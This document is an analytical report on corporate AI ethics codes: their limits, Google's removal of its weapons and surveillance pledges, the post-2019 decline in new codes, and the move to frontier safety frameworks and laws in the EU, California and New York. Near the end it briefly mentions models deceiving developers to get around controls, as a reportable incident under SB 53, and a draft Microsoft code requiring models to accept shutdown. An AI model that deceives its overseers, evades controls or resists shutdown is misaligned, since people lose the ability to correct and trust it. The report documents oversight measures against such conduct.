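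The wording of codes also causes problems. Taylor and Dencik point out that an instruction such as "be fair" means different things to different employees, while a precise list of harms can lead them to think that anything not listed is allowed. Codes also tend to address individuals, so someone can handle data carefully and follow every rule while the company sells the results for a harmful purpose. People at both organisations involved in the Cambridge Analytica affair claimed to have followed research ethics and privacy rules in their own work.

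In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd help explain why good intentions at companies often lead to little. They interviewed "ethics owners" in Silicon Valley, employees whose job is to deal with ethical problems across a company, and found that three common industry beliefs shaped this work: that talented engineers can work out the right answer themselves, that problems have technical solutions, and that a company can only be as ethical as the market allows. An ethics owner who shares these beliefs will tend to propose a better tool or a checklist, and will rarely suggest that the company shouldn't sell the product.

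*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023) describes the obstacles in more detail, based on interviews with technology workers who had to bring ethics into product development. Their companies put launching products first, so concerns that threatened a launch date were unwelcome. Managers set goals in numbers, and prevented harm is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on, even before companies began cutting their ethics teams. Workers who raised problems took a personal risk, particularly those from marginalised groups. The paper concludes that policies, practices and results had become separate from one another, which sociologists call decoupling.

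Audits could in principle reconnect a company's conduct with its stated principles, since an auditor checks one against the other. In 2022, when this kind of auditing was still new, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people who did it in seven countries for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024). The audits concentrated on bias, privacy and whether a system's decisions could be explained, and tended to neglect other principles. Auditors seldom involved the people a system affected, had few ways to measure success, and rarely reported to anyone outside the company. A company could therefore pass an audit without the public learning what the auditor had looked for.

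Principles sometimes lead to measurable changes in software. Percy and colleagues, three of whom worked for the gambling software company Playtech, examined a system that identifies customers at risk of gambling harm. In one operator's data, it was more accurate for women than for men. They changed the model, which lost some overall accuracy but reduced by 44% the gap between men and women in the share of at-risk customers it correctly identified. Fairness is easier to act on than most principles because engineers can measure it, so this success doesn't mean a company will also keep a promise to benefit society.

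### Google's removal of its pledges on weapons and surveillance

Google's 2018 principles offer the best test of a specific promise because they listed applications the company would not pursue. Some evidence suggests the list cost Google money. In October 2018, four months after publishing it, Google withdrew its bid for the Pentagon's cloud-computing contract and said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked government certifications for parts of the contract, so it might not have won anyway.

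On 4 February 2025, Google removed its whole list of AI applications it had promised not to pursue, including its pledges on weapons and surveillance. The new version has three broad principles, on bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. It still mentions international law and human rights, but as standards that Google's oversight should help the company meet. Critics who could once point to a project and argue that Google had promised not to do it now have to argue that Google's oversight of the project was inadequate, which is much harder for an outsider to show.

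James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the company's reasons in a blog post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that countries were competing to lead in it. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. Google's competitors had also been moving in this direction. OpenAI, for example, had dropped a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024.

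Human Rights Watch called it a worrying shift for a leading company like Google to abandon limits it had set for itself, and argued that this showed why voluntary principles can't replace law. Parul Koul, a Google engineer and president of a union for workers at its parent company, objected that Google hadn't consulted its staff or the public about the change. Staff had demanded a pledge of this kind in 2018, but by 2025 they had much less bargaining power.

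Google's argument is somewhat convincing for weapons. Someone who believes that democracies need AI for their defence can reasonably want Google to help, and the old pledge ruled out part of that work. The argument is much less convincing for surveillance, because the old pledge excluded only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. A company that wants to defend freedom and human rights should have had no difficulty keeping that part of the pledge.

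### Whether sincere codes work better

The cases don't support the assumption, common among critics of ethics washing, that sincere companies keep their promises and cynical ones don't. Axon appears to have been sincere for some time. Its ethics board described the company as "fastidious" about its commitments in 2019, and Axon gave outsiders more access than most companies would. But nothing obliged Axon to keep listening to the board, and it stopped when its chief executive wanted to announce a drone that he believed, perhaps just as sincerely, would save lives.

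Google's weapons pledge was more strategic, at least in its timing, since the company published it to calm a revolt. Yet it appears to have restricted what Google did for several years. A public and specific promise is awkward to break, whatever the reason for making it, because employees and journalists can quote it. Google's deletion of the list also suggests that the list still had some force, since a company has little reason to remove a pledge that doesn't restrict it. But Google only had to publish a new web page to delete it. The company didn't need anyone's permission, and nobody could claim compensation.

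Contracts are harder to escape than ethics codes. Deutsche Telekom's suppliers have to follow its AI guidelines whether or not anyone at the company believes in them, and Microsoft's limits on what customers may do with its software apply even if Microsoft imposed them only to protect its reputation. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, made a similar point about legislation. He told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop", because a company can set its ethics aside when enough money is at stake.

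## Why fewer codes appeared after 2019, and what took their place

The number of new codes was already falling in 2019. Several popular explanations involve events from 2022 or later, which can't have started the decline and can at most explain why the number stayed low.

### Whether most large companies already had a code

A company rarely needs a second general list of principles. If most of the firms likely to write one had done so by 2019, fewer new codes would have appeared afterward even without any loss of interest, as in the adoption model described earlier. This probably happened among the best-known companies, since Google, Microsoft, IBM, SAP and Deutsche Telekom had all published codes by the end of 2018.

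Large technology companies as a group were far from that point. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies, has repeatedly checked which of them publish AI principles. Its *Stakeholders can influence company behaviour* gives figures for the 100 firms in the first assessment. *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) and *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* cover 200 firms.

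| Assessment | Companies checked | Companies with public AI principles |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 100 | 14 |
| 2021 | the same 100 | 15 |
| 2021 | 200 | 33 |
| September 2023 | 200 | 52 |
| September 2024 | 200 | 71 |
| 2025 | 200 | 77 |

Only about a sixth of the 200 companies had principles in 2021, two years after the supposed peak. There was a real lull in the smaller group, where the number of companies with principles rose by a net of one between the first two assessments. It then rose by 14 more after the Alliance's coalition of investors began asking for principles in 2022.

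Companies without AI principles were less likely to publish them in 2025 than in 2024, so saturation doesn't fully explain the latest slowdown either. In 2024, 19 of the 148 companies that still lacked principles published some, or about 13%. In 2025, nine of the remaining 129 did, or 7%. If saturation were the only cause, the number of new codes would have shrunk but the percentage would have stayed about the same. The companies most willing to publish may already have done so, though, which would be a weaker form of saturation. Oracle, TSMC, Spotify and Uber still had no public principles in 2025, and some companies without them had persistently ignored investors' requests.

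These figures are inconsistent. AIwire (2022) reported that 20 of 150 companies in the 2021 assessment had principles, but the Alliance later gave 33 of 200 for the same year. Adding 50 companies would explain the difference only if they were about twice as likely as the original 150 to have principles, so the Alliance may also have changed how it counted. The total then rose from 71 to 77 in 2025, although nine new codes should have raised it to 80. Some companies may have withdrawn their principles, or the Alliance may have changed its criteria or its list of firms.

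### What critics, legislators and ChatGPT could have changed

Criticism of the codes may help explain the fall in new ones, since the timing fits. Wagner attacked the codes in 2018, and at the end of 2019 Bietti wrote that the word "ethics" was under siege in technology policy. AlgorithmWatch quoted her in 2020 and concluded that people in the technology community no longer took such an overused word seriously. A company that published a code in 2020 could expect accusations of ethics washing.

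Yet companies published nearly twice as many codes in 2020 as in 2019, so the criticism can't have deterred many of them. It may have had more effect on what they called their documents. Tan and Hoffmann note that the World Economic Forum later returned to the subject with recommendations on "responsible" generative AI, and Microsoft also prefers "responsible AI". Researchers who searched for "ethics" would have missed some of these documents and overestimated the decline.

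Criticism also shifted some of the work from writing principles to checking whether they were followed. Schiff and colleagues, who studied AI auditors, cite several critics to support the view that principles alone don't prevent unethical results. They describe a new AI auditing industry that includes start-ups, large accounting firms, software suppliers and standards bodies. But they say it grew rapidly because companies expected new laws, so criticism explains only part of the shift.

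Tan and Hoffmann believe the discussion of industrial AI ethics moved to legislation. They point to the EU's Data Act, AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act, and to measures in Canada and California. The Canadian measure was a bill that died in Parliament in January 2025. The European Commission published its white paper on AI in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in 2021, so these steps can't have caused the drop in 2019, though companies could have expected them.

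From 2021, a European company had a good reason to wait before writing a code, because it would soon have to use the EU AI Act's definition of a high-risk system, and its own definition might conflict with that. But an expected law can also prompt a company to write a code, as seems to have happened at BMW in 2020. In the Alliance's figures, companies added principles fastest in the year to September 2024, during which the EU adopted the Act. The law probably made general principles less useful to companies preparing to comply, without stopping others from publishing them.

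ChatGPT arrived in November 2022, well after the decline began, but it changed what companies made promises about. In July 2023, Microsoft committed to having independent experts attack its new, highly capable models before release, a practice called red teaming, to look for dangerous capabilities. It also promised to share summaries of the results (Microsoft, 2023). Promises like these have little in common with the 2018 lists of values, so a researcher collecting ethics codes could reasonably leave them out.

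### Cuts to ethics teams

Three large companies broke up well-known ethics teams within about a year. Twitter laid off most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft laid off the rest of its ethics and society team in early 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. That team once had about 30 people, who helped product designers apply the company's principles. In November 2023, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI.

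These cuts came three or four years after the number of new codes began to fall, so they may have reflected lower interest but didn't start it. They are also better evidence of whether companies followed their codes than of whether they published them. Microsoft, for example, kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company policy, but lost people who had helped apply that policy to product decisions.

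Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, however, records that its "responsible AI community" grew from 350 members to more than 400 in the second half of 2023, just after the cuts, and that 99% of employees had completed a training module on the subject. But Microsoft chose these measures. The "community" may include people who spend most of their time on other work, and a short course is a poor substitute for a specialist who can question a product before launch.

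The wider figures don't show companies abandoning AI ethics either. In 2023, the World Benchmarking Alliance found AI ethics committees or similar bodies at 19 of the 200 companies it assessed, and in 2024 it found them at 41. Some of that increase may come from companies that replaced full-time specialists with committees of managers who had other duties. By 2025 only 24 of the 200 explained how they governed AI internally, and none showed that it had comprehensively assessed the effects of its AI systems on human rights.

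### The closing of AlgorithmWatch's inventory

AlgorithmWatch stopped accepting submissions to its inventory of ethics guidelines in April 2024, when the list had 173 entries. In its notice, the group explained that it had run the inventory without dedicated funding and that its attempts to have volunteers maintain it had failed.

Tan and Hoffmann give a slightly different account. They mention declining community support, which fits the failed crowdsourcing, but add that companies were releasing fewer new or revised guidelines. AlgorithmWatch doesn't mention this, and Tan and Hoffmann cite no source for it. They may have known it from their work at ABB or inferred it from the closing. If they inferred it, using the closing as evidence that companies had lost interest would be circular.

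A small organisation without funding can abandon a list whether new documents are scarce or plentiful. A large number may even be harder to manage, since someone has to read and classify each submission. Volunteers can also lose interest in a list of codes while companies go on writing them. Even if lost interest did cause the list to close, it closed five years after the peak, so the closing can't show when the decline happened.

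The inventory had already fallen behind on company principles before it closed. It held 167 documents when Corrêa and colleagues used it and 173 at the end, yet the World Benchmarking Alliance recorded 19 more large technology companies with principles between 2021 and 2023 alone. If AlgorithmWatch published its log of submissions by year, including those it rejected, a steady fall in company submissions would support Tan and Hoffmann's argument much better than the inventory's closure does.

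### What companies published instead

Companies still published a great deal about AI ethics after 2019, which suggests they had not lost interest in it. But much of what they published was more technical than a list of values and written for a narrower audience.

Management standards are one example. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities for managing AI, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor can certify compliance and later withdraw the certificate. Under AlgorithmWatch's categories, revocable certificates count as binding, so a certified company has accepted more outside control than most companies that published principles in 2018.

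But the standard mostly governs procedure. A company can carefully assess the risks of selling face recognition to the police, record its reasons, make the sale and keep its certificate. Google's 2018 weapons pledge had no enforcement behind it, but it did prohibit a particular use of AI.

Microsoft has kept its early AI principles and added rules for particular groups. A company training page still lists fairness, reliability, safety, privacy, security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability, the same ideas Microsoft set out in *The Future Computed* in January 2018. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* binds customers who build products on its AI services. They must detect fraud when people create accounts and put strong technical controls on their applications' inputs, outputs and actions. These rules apply in addition to the contract under which the customer buys the service.

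Microsoft also has an internal Responsible AI Standard. A later edition of its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a revision that separates the duties of those who develop a system from those who deploy it. The revision sets different requirements for models, platforms and applications, and adds safeguards for riskier uses. A yearly count of new ethics principles would not include this work.

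The companies that build the most powerful models began publishing frontier safety frameworks in 2023. In these documents, a developer describes which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months.

Developers have also begun to publish rules for how their models should behave. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company wants the code to guide model development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its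 AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal reported that the draft requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

Codes from 2018 stated the company's values for engineers and customers, while a document like Microsoft's describes the conduct that engineers should train into a model. Engineers can test whether a model accepts shutdown much more easily than they can test a commitment to "inclusiveness". But training doesn't yet reliably produce the intended conduct, and Microsoft can revise the draft at any time.

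The newer documents also leave out much of what the older ones covered. Frontier frameworks deal with catastrophes and barely cover harms such as biased loan decisions. Companies' general principles still cover such subjects but put less emphasis on human rights. Among companies with principles in the World Benchmarking Alliance's sample, the share that explicitly mentioned human rights fell from 60% in 2023 to 53% in 2024, although the number rose from about 31 to about 38 because many more companies had principles.

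### A 2018 code beside a frontier safety framework

Google's AI principles and the frontier frameworks make a good comparison because California law now specifies what a framework must contain. The table compares Google's 2018 text with those requirements, taken from the copy of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online collection of AI legislation.

| | Google's AI principles, 2018 | Frontier safety framework under Californian law |
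|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Social benefit, bias, safety, accountability, privacy, science, weapons, surveillance | Catastrophic risk only |
| Definition of harm | "Overall harm", weighed against benefits | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds |
| Main readers | Staff, customers and the public | The public, state officials, outside evaluators and the developer's own staff |
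| Changes | At any time, without giving reasons | The developer must publish a material change and its justification within 30 days |
| Consequence of a breach | Criticism | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

In the framework, a developer has to describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft, and handles risks from its own internal use of a model. Google's promise to be "accountable to people" didn't specify any of these procedures.

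However, the law leaves the thresholds to the developer. If a framework promises that outside experts will test any model that could help make a biological weapon, and the developer releases one without that test, California's attorney general can sue. If the framework only promises to "consider" outside testing, the same release might break no rule. Penalizing developers for not following their own frameworks therefore gives a careful lawyer a reason to weaken the promises. Codes with no penalty gave companies less reason to hedge, though many were vague anyway.

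The $1 million penalty is also small for the companies concerned. The rules on frameworks apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the penalty is less than 0.2% of what they take in each year. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, it is 0.002%. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity from a lawsuit than about the fine.

### How the EU AI Act took in voluntary promises

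The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which echo several themes of the voluntary guidelines, mostly don't apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them by amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament approved this law in June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June.

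The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

- **2 February 2025:** The first prohibitions took effect.
- **2 August 2025:** Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect, but without fines for their providers.
- **2 August 2026:** Most of the Act's remaining rules took effect, and enforcement began.
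- **2 December 2026:** New prohibitions from the Digital Omnibus took effect, along with a transparency rule for some older systems that generate content.
- **2 December 2027:** Rules will apply to high-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment.
- **2 August 2028:** Rules will apply to high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

The high-risk rules for the listed areas were originally due in August 2026, so companies gained 16 months. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as helping companies while keeping the Act's main provisions. The changes also ban "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of people. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that Brussels has only given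 itself more time. Someone who wants the high-risk rules soon could also object to the delay but disagree that the requirements are too demanding.

The postponement happened partly because technical standards were late. The Act's requirements are broad, so companies need standards that tell them how to test a system or keep records. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard that gives companies a legal presumption of compliance came out in October 2026. It covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't carry that presumption.

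The Act also leaves room for voluntary documents, which some expected it to replace. It has a chapter on codes of conduct, which companies can adopt for systems outside the high-risk rules. For general-purpose models, the Commission hadn't yet requested standards by October 2026 and instead pointed companies to a Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, and Meta publicly refused in 2025. A company that follows the code doesn't gain the presumption of compliance, but it has a ready-made way to show regulators how it meets its duties.

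### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

American states instead require the largest AI developers to write their own safety frameworks and follow them. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, an amount of computing that only a few companies can afford.

The law openly builds on voluntary practice. In AGORA's copy, the legislature finds that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. This fits poorly with the theory that voluntary promises hold off legislation, because the developers' frameworks gave legislators a model to copy and made it harder to argue that the requirement was unworkable. The frameworks may still have influenced how strict the law was, since it requires little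 that the leading companies weren't already doing.

SB 53 does add legal duties and protections that no company's code could provide. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Employees who assess such risks are protected from retaliation when they report serious dangers. Google employees who protested against Maven in 2018 had only petitions, leaks and resignations to rely on.

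New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and she signed amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations without being specific enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act into line with California's law.

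The two laws now share long passages but differ in some important details. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject in its framework, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. That wording gives New York's attorney general a better argument against a vague framework. New York also allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million after a first violation. Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners and pay for the office that supervises them. Customers and injured people cannot sue under the Act.

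New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state is already preparing to enforce it. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026. The state's financial regulator has opened registration for large developers.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a statute that the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An audit could catch a developer that publishes a framework and ignores it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable defence of letting companies write their own frameworks,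 but it holds only if officials and outsiders can recognise a weak one.

A federal bill would address this weakness. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a July summary, describes a requirement similar to the states' rules, under which developers would have to publish and follow a framework. The bill would also have a new Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for the framework's contents, so developers could no longer satisfy the law with one that promised almost nothing. The rulemaking would have a 180-day timeline.

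These laws affect only a handful of developers, and the EU's high-risk rules are still a year or more away. Most companies that use AI can still decide whether to publish principles. In July 2026, the World Benchmarking Alliance (2026) again counted 77 of 200 large technology companies that do so. It also pointed out that no standard rule requires companies to disclose how AI affects their workforce, a subject that workers and their representatives had raised during Industry 4.0.
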